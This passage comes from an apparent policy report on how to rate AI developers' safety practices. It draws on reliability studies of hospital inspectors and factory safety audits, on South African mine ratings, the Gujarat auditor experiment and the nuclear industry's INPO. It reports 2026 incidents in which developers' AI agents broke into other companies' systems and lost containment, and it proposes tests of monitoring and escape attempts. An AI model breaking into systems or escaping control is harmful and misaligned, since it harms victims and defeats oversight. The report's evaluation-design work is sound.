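In *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016) tested how well the Care Quality Commission's inspectors of English hospitals agreed with each other. In 2013 and 2014 the Commission was piloting a new system that resembles rating by area. Teams of Commission staff, clinicians, managers and patient advocates rated services as "outstanding", "good", "requires improvement" or "inadequate" in five domains: safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness and leadership.

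The researchers sent ten short extracts from earlier inspection reports to people who had just inspected 19 hospital trusts. Each person had to say which domain each extract belonged to and what rating it deserved, and 286 people (65% of those asked) did so for all ten. The researchers then combined individual answers to model the majority vote of groups of different sizes.

Krippendorff's alpha for ratings was about 0.79 for individuals and 0.85 for groups of five. For domains, it was only 0.34 and 0.55. Inspectors could mostly agree on how good or bad something was, but not on which domain it belonged to. A hospital without translators, for instance, might be failing on safety, effectiveness or responsiveness.

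This is a problem for rating by area, because a finding filed under the wrong area lowers the wrong team's grade. Merging three of the domains raised alpha for groups of five from 0.55 to 0.72, though the gain could have been due to chance. The seven illustrative areas for AI developers have boundary rules, such as the one separating monitoring from incident response, but nobody has tested whether raters would apply them the same way.

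Ten extracts are too few for precise figures, and the alpha of 0.85 could plausibly be anything from 0.57 to 0.95. Agreement also varied widely between extracts. On one, 93% of people chose "good", while on another they split almost evenly between "good" and "requires improvement". The survey was also easier than a real inspection, because everyone read the same words, whereas inspectors on a ward see and hear different things. But the simulated groups couldn't discuss the extracts, and discussion sometimes helped during real inspections, though Boyd and colleagues also watched discussions in which people's views moved further apart or a few members did most of the talking.

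People with more experience of inspections didn't reliably agree more, and the mix of professions in a group made almost no difference. Some disagreements were about principle. One inspector asked how colleagues could call a department good when it had suffered three "never events", errors so serious that they should never happen, in six months. Another replied that its measures to prevent any more were the best he had ever seen. The Commission's policy was to rate current quality rather than recent action, but some inspectors gave credit for improvement anyway. Raters would probably have the same argument about a developer that rebuilt its monitoring after a break-in, so they need a rule for such cases in advance.

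### Safety auditors in factories

Companies have relied on safety audits for decades, but by 2010 researchers had formally tested rater agreement for only three of 17 relevant audit methods, with mostly poor results.

Kuusisto tested a method from 1970 that grades 30 activities from poor to excellent. At each of six American companies, he compared his own grades with an employee's. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from −0.03 to 0.47. Both sides could easily have been wrong, since he spent only about three hours at one plant with almost 3,000 employees, and one of the company evaluators had been a safety director for only six months.

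At the large plant, Kuusisto gave a fairly high mark for investigating near-accidents because the company had written instructions for it. The company's evaluator gave the lowest mark because, to their knowledge, nobody investigated near-accidents. An outsider with three hours would usually see the instructions but not whether anyone followed them.

Kuusisto avoided that problem in three Finnish companies by comparing his marks with those of students who had the same information. Agreement was better, with weighted kappas from 0.36 to 0.83, but only six of the 19 students reached 0.70. He also developed a more detailed method with 55 items. When he tested it at another Finnish company, he agreed most with the managing director and least with the employees' safety representative. One company isn't enough to establish a pattern, but the result is a concern for a rater that mostly interviews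 managers.

Experienced auditors can disagree too. The Institute for Work & Health describes a 2003 study by Dyjack and others in which two auditors, both with doctorates and more than 15 years' experience, used an audit they had helped to design. They spent a day at each of four workplaces and scored 102 clauses from 0 to 5 without discussing them. Their scores agreed poorly, with weighted kappas between 0.12 and 0.28. Yet their average scores for each workplace differed by less than half a point, so the averages alone would have suggested that they largely agreed.

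Detailed criteria may be part of the reason raters disagree. Boyd and colleagues cite research suggesting that inspectors can agree better on a few broad standards than on many narrow ones, partly because they can keep them all in mind during a visit. This counts against the five-level scale for monitoring, which has three conditions at every level. The conditions still seem worth having, because without them raters could agree on a grade based on the same vague impression, and the developer wouldn't know what to fix. But a rater should test the scale before using it and drop any condition on which its staff can't agree.

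### How to test a forecast

To test predictive validity, a researcher records the grades, later counts each company's failures, and checks whether companies with lower grades had more. The usual summary is a correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. It would be negative if high grades went with few failures, and near 0 if grades did not predict failures.

Poor agreement limits what any such test can find, as Kuusisto points out. A standard formula from psychology multiplies the true correlation by the square root of the two measures' reliabilities. Suppose the true correlation between the quality of safety work and failures is −0.6, the reliability of the grades is 0.5, and the reliability of the failure count is 0.8. The researcher would then expect to see −0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about −0.38. (Kappa isn't quite the same as reliability in this formula, but a low kappa has a similar effect.)

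Failure counts can be less reliable than the grades, because they include only failures that somebody notices and reports. They are also hard to compare between companies of different sizes, which have different numbers of chances to fail. And a correct low grade can look like a false alarm if the developer responds by repairing its monitoring and so prevents an accident.

### Stars for South African mines

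The best-known test of this kind examined the International Safety Rating System, which the American International Loss Control Institute published in 1978. The mining version gave mines up to five stars. It had almost 1,000 questions, but according to the Institute for Work & Health, it omitted some major mining hazards while covering minor ones in detail. It awarded 260 points for setting standards and having procedures to maintain them, and only 40 for workers and managers following the rules when auditors were watching.

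In 1988, two researchers, Eisner and Leger, compared the stars of 33 South African sites with their death rates and reportable injury rates. They found these correlations:

| | 1985 | 1986 |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate | −0.14 | −0.23 |
| Reportable injury rate | 0.07 | 0.02 |

If the stars had tracked safety well, all four correlations would have been strongly negative. Those for deaths are negative, but none of the four is statistically significant. The study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, though. Even if all 33 sites counted in both years, a correlation of −0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere between about −0.53 and 0.12.

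The ratings also varied little. In 1986, 58% of mines had five stars and another 27% had four. To get five stars, a mine had to score at least 90% in every part of the audit, which the researchers thought was about as close to perfection as a mine could get. Yet several five-star mines regularly had several deaths a year. Eisner and Leger had a "strong, though unproved, presumption" that the auditing was biased. If so, a fairer auditor might have found a better correlation with the same questions.

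The injury figures were probably a worse measure of safety than the stars. *Safety in South African mines* (Eisner and Leger, 1988), a separate study of accident statistics, found that death rates in underground gold and coal mines had stayed level for a decade while reported injury rates fell rapidly. It found no evidence that better safety explained the fall. Reporting may have changed instead, since a broken finger is much easier to leave out of the statistics than a death.

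In September 1986, a welding accident at the Kinross gold mine started a fire that burned plastic-covered wiring and the foam on the tunnel walls, filling the mine with toxic smoke. Time reported 177 dead, one missing and 235 injured, making it the worst gold-mine disaster in South Africa's history. The mine's manager acknowledged under questioning that it had lost its five-star rating the year before and had dropped to three stars, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). The newspaper said three stars implied serious safety problems for a mine with 8,000 employees.

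This may have been a successful warning, but how impressive it is depends on how many other mines had the same warning. The Los Angeles Times reported that 25 of the 82 rated major mines had five stars. That leaves 70% with fewer than five, so most disasters would strike such a mine even if the ratings were unrelated to risk. The later figures of 58% and 27% would leave only 15% of mines with three stars or fewer, which would make the Kinross rating more informative. The two counts may cover different groups of mines. Either way, this is a single mine whose rating people looked up because it had burned, and a three-star rating would not have shown its owners that the foam needed replacing.

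### More encouraging results, and what SALP could add

Some studies have produced more favorable evidence for safety audits. In 1989, Uusitalo and Mattila audited 11 companies in two industries, using the method that Kuusisto later tested. Some of the companies had low accident rates and others had high ones. The Institute for Work & Health notes that their figures allow ten comparisons, one for each of the audit's five sections in each industry. The low-accident companies scored higher in seven of the ten. Two sections, on controlling industrial hazards and on investigating and reporting accidents, clearly separated the groups.

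This is mildly good evidence. Ten coin tosses would give at least seven heads about 17% of the time, and the ten comparisons weren't independent, since they came from the same companies. The study also compared scores with past accident rates, so it didn't test whether the scores predict later accidents. But it does suggest that some parts of an audit can be much more informative than others, which an overall score would hide.

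In another study, LaMontagne and others tested whether scores rise when safety work improves. They audited seven factories before and after a programme to improve workplace safety, along with eight that received only a programme on healthy living. Scores rose more at the seven factories in all four sections of the audit, though the difference was statistically significant in only one. A rating of AI developers has to pass the same kind of test, because a developer has little reason to fix its monitoring if its grade will stay the same.

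SALP would allow a much larger test, since one agency graded every working nuclear plant in the United States for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Historical Data Summary of the Systematic Assessment of Licensee Performance* lists the latest grades as of the end of 1991. It has 75 entries, some covering more than one reactor, with seven area grades each. Only 16 of those 525 grades are as low as a 3, so a researcher would mostly be comparing plants that got a 1 with plants that got a 2.

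The list also shows why famous failures make poor tests. In 1991, Maine Yankee and two of the three reactors at Millstone had a 1 for operations, and both plants were in serious trouble by 1996. But nearly half the entries on the list (36 of 75) had a 1 for operations, and the boards had issued newer grades by 1996.

A fair study would include every plant and count events in the year or two after each report. Automatic shutdowns would be a better outcome measure than inspection findings, because a low grade brought more inspectors, who would find more faults. Using shutdowns is also less circular, since the 1988 manual barred boards from using the NRC's counts of such events when grading. Board members would still have known about a bad run of shutdowns, so the researcher should check whether grades improve a forecast of next year's shutdowns based on last year's alone.

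### The AI Safety Index and the break-ins of 2026

The latest AI Safety Index, which covers evidence up to 3 June 2026, ranked Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta highest. Between July and September, those four companies disclosed or confirmed a series of break-ins by their models, including the one at Hugging Face. None of the five lower-ranked developers did so.

The four highest-ranked of the nine companies are the four that disclosed break-ins. Taken at face value, this is the reverse of what a safety rating should predict. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because only one of the 126 ways to pick four companies out of nine picks exactly the top four. The correlation between a high rank and a disclosed break-in is about 0.87.

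Some of the break-ins had already happened by 3 June, so the Index couldn't have forecast them. Its reviewers missed these, which is unsurprising because they relied on published evidence and a survey. The Future of Life Institute also says the Index assesses how responsibly companies behave, and a company can behave responsibly by admitting to a break-in. But a customer who chose a developer for its C+, expecting its agents not to break into other people's systems, would have been disappointed.

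Capability is one possible explanation, because breaking into a well-defended company takes skill and the leading developers probably have the most skilful agents. The Future of Life Institute's report describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of previously unknown software flaws and wrote working attacks on them, in some cases for less than $50 a run. If capability is the main cause, lower-ranked developers' agents should start breaking into companies too as their models catch up. A tester could check this now by putting every developer's best agent in the same sealed environment and seeing which ones try to get out.

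Another possible explanation is that the top companies test more. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all said their models had attacked real systems during tests, and a developer that rarely tests its agents' hacking skills has few chances to report such an accident. The five lower-ranked companies all received a D- or an F for Risk Assessment in the Index.

Counting test runs would help settle this. Suppose one developer has two break-ins in 100,000 runs, or one in 50,000, and another has none in 5,000. The second developer's clean record is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.06%, or one in 1,700, which is 30 times the first developer's observed rate. A developer that hardly tests isn't safer for it, since its customers may be the first to discover what its agents can do.

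The lower-ranked companies' agents may also have broken into other companies without their developers disclosing it or noticing. None of these developers scored above a D for information sharing. But victims can disclose break-ins too. Hugging Face announced the July intrusion before OpenAI had connected it to its own agents. If lower-ranked developers' agents were often breaking into other companies, some victims would probably have noticed, although tracing an attack to a particular developer is hard. A researcher could ask companies that host code and data how many automated intrusions they have seen and where they came from.

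Finally, the Index may measure the wrong things for this purpose. Its indicators barely cover monitoring and containment, which would be a weakness even without the break-ins. The top companies also did badly in the domain that includes monitoring, where the best grade was a D+.

Capability, testing and disclosure together probably explain most of the pattern, and good grades didn't offset them because of the gap in what the Index measures. This is a guess, since checking it would require counts of runs and incidents from all nine companies. The break-ins therefore don't show that the Index ranks companies backwards, but they also give no reason to think it can forecast this kind of failure.

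The records are uneven across developers, as California's suit against OpenAI shows. The suit alleges that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times. No court has tested that allegation, and even if the number is right, a researcher would need comparable counts from the other eight developers before using it. Without them, OpenAI would look worst mainly because it had been investigated.

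One indicator in the Index covers how companies handle serious incidents, so the summer's break-ins can affect the grades in the next edition. Comparing those grades with the same break-ins would then show a relationship because the reviewers had already considered the break-ins when grading.

### Nine developers are very few

Even with perfect records, a comparison of nine developers could detect only a very strong relationship. The usual measure for two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. With nine companies and no ties, it is

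ρ = 1 − Σd² ÷ 120

where d is the difference between a company's places in the two rankings, and Σd² is the sum of the squared differences. To pass the usual 5% test, the correlation must reach about 0.7.

A rating would fail the test if it ranked all nine developers in the right order for later failures but swapped the first and the sixth. Each of those two would be five places out, so Σd² would be 25 + 25 = 50 and the correlation would be 0.58. A true correlation of 0.5 would be useful to an insurer, but a study of nine developers would detect it only about one time in five. A study would need about 29 developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

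Other industries have far more companies to study. *Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data*, for example, matched safety audits to compensation claims at 1,240 firms in Ontario. Rating the same AI developers repeatedly would add data, but rating nine developers four times provides less evidence than rating 36 developers once, because a company tends to have the same strengths and habits every year.

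A small sample can also pass the test for the wrong reason, as the Index does with its correlation of 0.87. Passing makes luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't distinguish careless companies from capable or talkative ones.

### Tests that a rater could run

The obvious first step is for the rater to have two panels grade the same evidence independently, then publish their raw agreement and kappa for each area. One round won't settle much. In the invented example at the start, a kappa of 0.5 from 63 grades is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.27 to 0.73. A cheaper version could copy the hospital survey by sending short descriptions of alerts, escapes and refusals to a few dozen trained raters. That would also test whether they put each finding in the same area.

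Panels that grade from the same evidence file can agree and still be wrong, because they share any mistakes in the file. In a few areas each cycle, the rater should send two teams to collect evidence separately. Developers won't like hosting two teams, but if one team finds a group of unmonitored runs and the other doesn't, the rater learns that the grade may depend on who collected the evidence, which discussion among the panels wouldn't reveal.

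Developers can already test their monitors by planting misbehaviour, and planted faults can also show what raters miss. Someone outside the panel could prepare a realistic file for an imaginary developer, hide 20 faults in it, and count how many the panel finds. If the panel finds 14, its true detection rate is probably between 46% and 88%. The file should include faults that take several records to spot, such as a containment team and a monitoring team each relying on the other. A fictional file is safer than false records in a live system, where an engineer might act on them, but its faults may be easier to find than real ones.

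Near-miss records would give a rater more events to count than disasters do. These events could include agents that tried to leave a test and hit a barrier, or serious alerts that nobody answered in time. The counts still have to be fairly large to compare developers reliably. If two developers ran the same number of agents and had 10 and 20 near misses, a difference that big would arise by luck about 10% of the time. With 20 and 40, it would arise about 1% of the time.

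Companies that report near misses honestly could look worst. At one Finnish plant Kuusisto visited, supervisors seldom heard about near misses, so the plant's records would have looked excellent. A rater should count near misses by running the same search on every developer's logs, then divide by the number of runs. It should also keep checking near misses against serious failures, because the two can follow different trends, as injuries and deaths did in South Africa.

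Forecasts for each area would test the raters' judgement most directly. After grading, each panel member could write down the chance of a specific event in the next 12 months, such as an agent from that developer reaching an outside system without permission. Before anyone makes a forecast, the rating organisation would define the event and decide how to check whether it happened. It could then use the Brier score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, so if the event occurred, a forecast of 80% would score 0.04 and a forecast of 50% would score 0.25.

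The raters should compare their forecasts with those of someone who knows only how capable each developer's models are and how many tests it runs. If the raters' forecasts aren't more accurate, their grades add nothing to the forecast. Nine developers and seven areas would give 63 forecasts a year, which is still a small number but much better than nine. Some forecasts will prompt repairs that prevent the predicted event, so the raters should record what each developer changed during the year and report those cases separately. Keeping the forecasts secret would make the test cleaner, but a rater that expects an agent to break out should tell the developer.

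## Choosing and paying the rater

A rater can follow a good grading procedure and still go easy on a developer that pays it or decides whether to invite it back. Four kinds of organisation could do the rating, each with a different weakness.

### Four kinds of rater

| Rater | Access | Skill | Independence | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | As much as the law gives it | Hard to recruit on government salaries | Doesn't need developers' money, but answers to politicians | Strong, if lawmakers grant it |
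| Industry body | Deep, since members can lend it staff | High | Weak unless outsiders control the board | Strong only if the law makes membership compulsory |
| Private auditor | What the contract allows | Can pay for specialists | Weak if the developer chooses and pays it | None of its own |
| Non-profit | What the developer agrees to | High, but very few people | Can refuse fees, but needs donors and invitations | None |

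A developer can't turn away an inspector with legal authority, which is the best argument for using a government agency. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, compared ways to make developers meet security standards, drawing on seven US schemes in industries such as nuclear power and chemicals. They rated government enforcement high for both security and likely compliance, and industry-led certification medium-low for both. Government enforcement would also burden companies most. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements and cover only security, but a rating of practice would need the same access.

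Politicians can undermine an agency's independence by telling it to inspect less, as they recently told the NRC. Four of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index are also based outside the United States, and an American agency would have power over them only through their American business. Brundage and colleagues add that Chinese and American restrictions on moving data could keep foreign auditors out altogether.

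The case for non-profits is the simplest because they already do this work. They have found real faults inside developers, and they can refuse a company's money. But a developer may not let a non-profit back in after it publishes a harsh report, and the non-profit's donors may have their own views about AI.

### An industry body under government supervision

*AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) proposes copying the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokerage firms must join to trade securities. FINRA writes and enforces rules for more than 3,000 firms, and their fees cover its $1.3 billion budget. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves the rules and can reverse them. Minor rule changes take effect immediately, and the agency then has 60 days to undo them.

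For AI, Congress would create a supervising agency and make every large developer join an industry body, probably the Frontier Model Forum. The body could fine a developer or suspend a model. Thomas argues that this would solve several problems. Developers' staff would help write the rules, so the rules would reflect what insiders know. The body could pay market salaries. Because every developer would have to meet the same standard, none would lose customers by being careful. Today an agreement between rivals to slow down or spend more on safety could break competition law, but a statute could protect it.

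Thomas accepts that the industry might capture such a body, and suggests independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and an agency willing to intervene. He expects about a dozen members, and thinks so few would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers. That is probably true for the public and the agency. But a dozen companies would know each other well, and each would be grading direct competitors, so they could easily start to avoid embarrassing one another. Thomas wants every member to have a seat on the board, so with twelve members, independent directors would need 13 of 25 seats to outvote them.

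The proposal suits rule-making better than rating. Companies can reasonably help define a good monitoring test, but they shouldn't vote on whether a rival passed it.

### A market of accredited auditors

Brundage and colleagues would rather have private auditors, including non-profits, under a strong overseer. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The AI version would be a non-profit that sets standards, subject to the government's final approval, checks the quality of audits, and can take away an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would come in tiers, with endorsements for specialities. A lead auditor would take responsibility for the whole audit and hire specialists for the parts it couldn't do itself.

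A market for auditors is attractive because it can grow by drawing on law firms, accountants and security testers, which companies already trust with their secrets. Competing auditors would also try different methods, so one bad method wouldn't spoil every grade.

Thomas objects to a similar plan, in which licensed auditors check whether developers achieve certain outcomes, because the overseer would have to run its own tests to know whether the auditors were right, and so would pay for the same work twice. The overseer could greatly reduce this cost by repeating only a small random sample of the tests. He also criticises SB 813, a California bill still pending in April 2026, under which a state commission would license private verifiers and developers who used them would get some protection from lawsuits. Developers could decline to take part, so the bill would do little about a careless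 company that competes with careful ones.

The larger danger in any such market is that auditors compete to please the companies that hire them.

### When the rated company chooses

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that turned mortgages into bonds chose which credit rating agencies to pay. A bank could ask several agencies for a preliminary view and hire the most generous. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that 83% of the mortgage securities that received Moody's top grade in 2006 were later downgraded. Poor models and a collapse in house prices explain much of that, but an agency that improved its models risked losing customers to one that didn't.

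Shopping for ratings inflates grades even if every rater is honest. Suppose each of three raters independently has a 60% chance of giving a developer the right level, a 20% chance of going one level too high and a 20% chance of going one too low. A reader who checked each rater's record separately would find no bias, because errors in either direction are equally likely. But if the developer gets all three grades privately and publishes the best one, the published grade will be too high whenever at least one rater errs upwards, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. It will be too low less than 1% of the time.

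### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, where certain polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state's pollution regulator. Traditionally, each plant chose its auditor and paid it directly.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years. They took 473 plants, randomly moved 233 of them to the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

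- Plants got an auditor at random instead of choosing one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent technical staff went back to a random 20% of the auditors' readings and measured again, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if the back-checks showed that their readings were accurate.

The old system had largely failed. Auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' false readings tended to cluster just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the limit.

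Actual pollution fell too, by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the dirtiest plants. These plants presumably expected the regulator to act now that it could see the true figures.

Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time. They reported more truthfully at plants in the new system while continuing to report falsely at plants that had hired them directly. Because the same firms behaved differently under different incentives, the improvement can't be explained by the new system getting more honest firms.

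The experiment can't show which incentive mattered most, because random assignment, central payment and back-checks all began together. Central payment also combined two changes, since auditors no longer depended on the plant and received enough money to do the work. The accuracy bonus came a year later, so comparing the two years gives some evidence of its effect, but by then auditors had also learned to take the back-checks seriously. The package worked, but a rating scheme that copied only the central pool would be relying on a part that wasn't tested separately.

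### What would carry over to AI developers

The lesson about incentives isn't specific to smoke, so it probably applies to AI raters, as does the idea of back-checks. With nine developers and seven areas, checking 20% of the grades would mean repeating about 13 each cycle, which is affordable if each repeat covers one area.

Back-checks transfer less well. A second inspector can measure emissions from the same chimney and compare them with a legal limit, but whether an incident team responds well is partly a judgement, so a back-check that disagrees wouldn't prove that the first rater was dishonest. It makes sense to back-check the facts first, for instance by planting the same misbehaviour again or drawing another sample of agent runs.

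A lottery also needs enough eligible raters. Suppose three organisations can rate a whole developer, but one once advised that developer and another has just hired the developer's head of monitoring. Only the third is eligible. In practice, few organisations could enter the lottery at all, because most specialise. Apollo Research, for example, looks for deception, and SecureBio looks for biological risks.

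Finally, the Gujarat regulator could fine a plant or close it. Truthful grades for AI developers might change nothing if nobody with power acts on them.

### Evaluators and their money in late 2026

Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that only a few hundred people worked full time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK government's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, which suggests that a government can recruit evaluators. The institute's American counterpart had far fewer resources.

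Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. If he is right, none of the non-profits is close to being able to rate a whole developer alone.

Philanthropists and developers both fund evaluators. METR took no payment for its report on the Hugging Face break-in, which removes the most obvious reason to doubt it. But OpenAI still decided who got access and what they could see. An evaluator that takes no fee can feel the same pressure to stay on good terms with the developer as one that does.

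In September, President Trump's voluntary accord encouraged developers to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), it was still unclear how these outsiders would get funding, how much access they would have and whom they would report to. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model".

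Anyone can call themselves an AI auditor. California's AB 1405, a bill introduced in 2025, would create a state register where auditors enrol and a way for people to report their misconduct. The register would make bad auditors easier to trace, but it wouldn't show that the others are competent or, by itself, change who chooses and pays auditors.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

A rater also depends on employees who are willing to talk. Three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, lost their jobs at OpenAI around the start of October 2026 and later criticised its assessor programme. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

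OpenAI says the dismissed researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal, which first reported the dismissals, cited people familiar with the matter who said the company accused the researchers of sharing confidential information with an outside safety organisation (quoted in thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), OpenAI's research leaders said their investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers had described, but they didn't say what it was. They also said OpenAI has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

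The researchers call this a pretext. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him, without giving details or putting anything in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that he believes the real reason was his repeated warning that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. The three researchers' public letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

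The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI may have a good reason that it can't publish without exposing private matters, but a company with a bad reason could issue much the same statement. One of the researchers' fears, raised by Balesni, was that OpenAI would use the dismissals to cut off METR. So far it has not, and in November it signed a new agreement with METR.

CNBC quoted a post in which Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones. Such fear damages a rater's work, whoever is right. But a developer needs to be able to dismiss people who leak its secrets. The contract should therefore state what employees may tell the rater. If the developer disciplines someone over contact with the rater, an outside arbitrator should see the evidence.

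### Remedies and what they cost

Pooling fees, which breaks the link between a particular grade and a particular payment, is the most important remedy because ordinary safeguards against dependence on one client don't fit such a small market. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields, concern usually starts when a client provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's annual fees. If one rater graded all nine developers for equal fees, each would provide 11%. If three raters split the developers equally, each developer would provide 33% of its rater's fees.

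A developer that dislikes its grade can stop contributing to a voluntary pool. Contributions paid several years in advance would help, and a legal levy would help more. The pool also needs an independent manager, or the largest contributors will choose the rater together. Fines shouldn't fund the pool, because a rater that earned money from bad grades would have its own conflict of interest. Thomas mentions a similar complaint about FINRA.

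Insurers could pay the rater instead. They lose money if a grade is too generous, so Brundage and colleagues consider them natural customers for accurate audits. Thomas is less hopeful. The pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, less than the cover on a single airliner. Cyber insurers struggled for decades because data about their clients was secret and soon out of date, though they eventually got clients to adopt basic protections. Insurers might therefore pay to find out which developers lack an incident team, but an insurer whose losses are capped has little reason to pay for answers to the hardest questions about catastrophes.

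Assigning raters by lot prevents developers from shopping for a lenient one, but for now the field is too small for a full lottery. A central body could choose a lead rater and draw lots only for the specialists in areas where several qualify. It could also draw lots for the people who do the back-checks, since they need less knowledge of the whole company.

Fixed terms are easier to start with. A rater that has three cycles and can't be renewed or dismissed early for its findings gains little by being lenient. The drawback is that each new rater would have to learn the company's systems from scratch. Fixed terms also protect bad raters, so the overseer needs a way to remove a rater for incompetence. Individual assessors should serve shorter terms than the rater itself. Chiodo warns that embedded auditors who get a desk and go to Friday drinks start to see the staff as friends, and Lilian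 Edwards, an emerita law professor, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's article.

Cooling-off periods stop people from moving straight between a rater and a developer it rates. They matter in both directions, because an assessor hoping for a job may be lenient and a former employee may be loyal or bitter. For example, the three researchers OpenAI dismissed would know where to look in its monitoring, but OpenAI could reasonably object to their grading it. There are only a few hundred evaluators, so a two-year ban would exclude many of the best. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting recent employees do narrow technical tasks under a lead auditor with no such ties. Many experts also hold shares in developers, which are hard to sell quickly if the company is private, so lead auditors shouldn't hold any in a company they audit.

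Second ratings catch mistakes as well as favouritism. A full review costs perhaps $1 million, and the developer must show its secrets to another team. The second rater needs the same access as the first, or a disagreement between them means little. If the developer commissions the second rating, it is again shopping for a favourable grade, unless both grades are published whatever the results.

The easiest remedy for a rater's conflict of interest is to publish its contract with the developer. Readers could see who paid, who could end the work, what the rater could not publish, and whether the two sides had other business together. The AI Evaluator Forum already wants embedded evaluators to have no owners among the developers, no other significant business with them, and no pay that depends on the findings. Published terms would let anyone check the first two conditions. Disclosure doesn't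 remove a conflict, though, and few customers will read a contract. It mostly helps other raters, who can refuse terms worse than a competitor's.

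## Publishing the grade and attaching consequences to it

A developer has little reason to act on a low grade that nobody it cares about will see. A rater can publish its grades or show them only to people with power over the developer. American nuclear plants received public SALP grades and private grades from their own industry at the same time.

### The nuclear industry's private grades

The private grades come from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that the utilities created in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. Most of its board members are chief executives of utilities. After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the US government set up the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling. In 2011 the commission described how INPO worked because it wanted to know whether oil companies could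 do the same.

INPO evaluated each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, with a team of about 20. Roughly a third of the team were permanent inspectors, and another third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months. The rest were peers who joined for that one inspection and could not come from the utility under review. Each evaluation took five or six weeks, starting with two weeks studying data the plant had sent, followed by two weeks at the site.

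Teams examined operations, maintenance and engineering, as well as matters that cut across departments, such as training, safety culture and how well the plant corrected its own faults. They watched operators handle simulator exercises and, where possible, real startups and shutdowns. INPO avoided checklists because it didn't want plants to concentrate on ticking boxes.

The team looked at many areas but gave each site a single grade from 1, the best, to 5. Every year, usually in November, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 utilities in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant problems serious enough to trigger a shutdown, and no site had received one since the late 1980s. At a larger dinner, INPO named only the plants with a 1. A former head of nuclear operations at a major utility compared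 getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

This arrangement gets the attention of people who could otherwise leave safety to their staff. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that attendance at the meeting on plant evaluations was mandatory. Michael Morris, who ran American Electric Power, told the publication that he always knew what was going on at the company's two nuclear reactors but was less clear about two of its coal-fired units.

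Joseph Rees titled his 1994 study of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, and that mutual dependence is much of why rivals' opinions mattered. In a passage the commission quotes, Rees writes that the industry mobilised partly against "a mutual internal threat, unsafe nuclear utilities". Each utility had kept to itself before the accident, but afterwards they all understood that another meltdown anywhere might close their own plants.

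Sites with top grades also paid lower insurance premiums. Utilities insure their plants against damage, decontamination and interruptions to power generation through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a company they own together. At least once a year, the insurer could read the grades at INPO's office, though it couldn't take copies. No utility had ever left INPO, but one that did would have had to show the insurer that it had arranged equivalent oversight, and in practice the insurer's board would soon have discussed dropping its coverage.

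### The regulator behind INPO

INPO couldn't close a plant itself, but the NRC could. The two met four times a year, and INPO told the NRC when it found serious problems at a particular plant.

At Peach Bottom, for example, INPO's inspectors reported pervasive safety problems from December 1984 on, including employees asleep on the job. INPO found the owner's response inadequate, so it scheduled more inspections and sent more letters. Its concerns helped prompt the NRC to shut the plant in 1987. When the owner submitted a plan to restart, a panel of industry figures convened by INPO condemned it, and several of the company's top executives lost their jobs.

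On this evidence, INPO's private assessment was much more accurate than SALP's rating of 2 for operations, but people living near Peach Bottom could see only the SALP rating.

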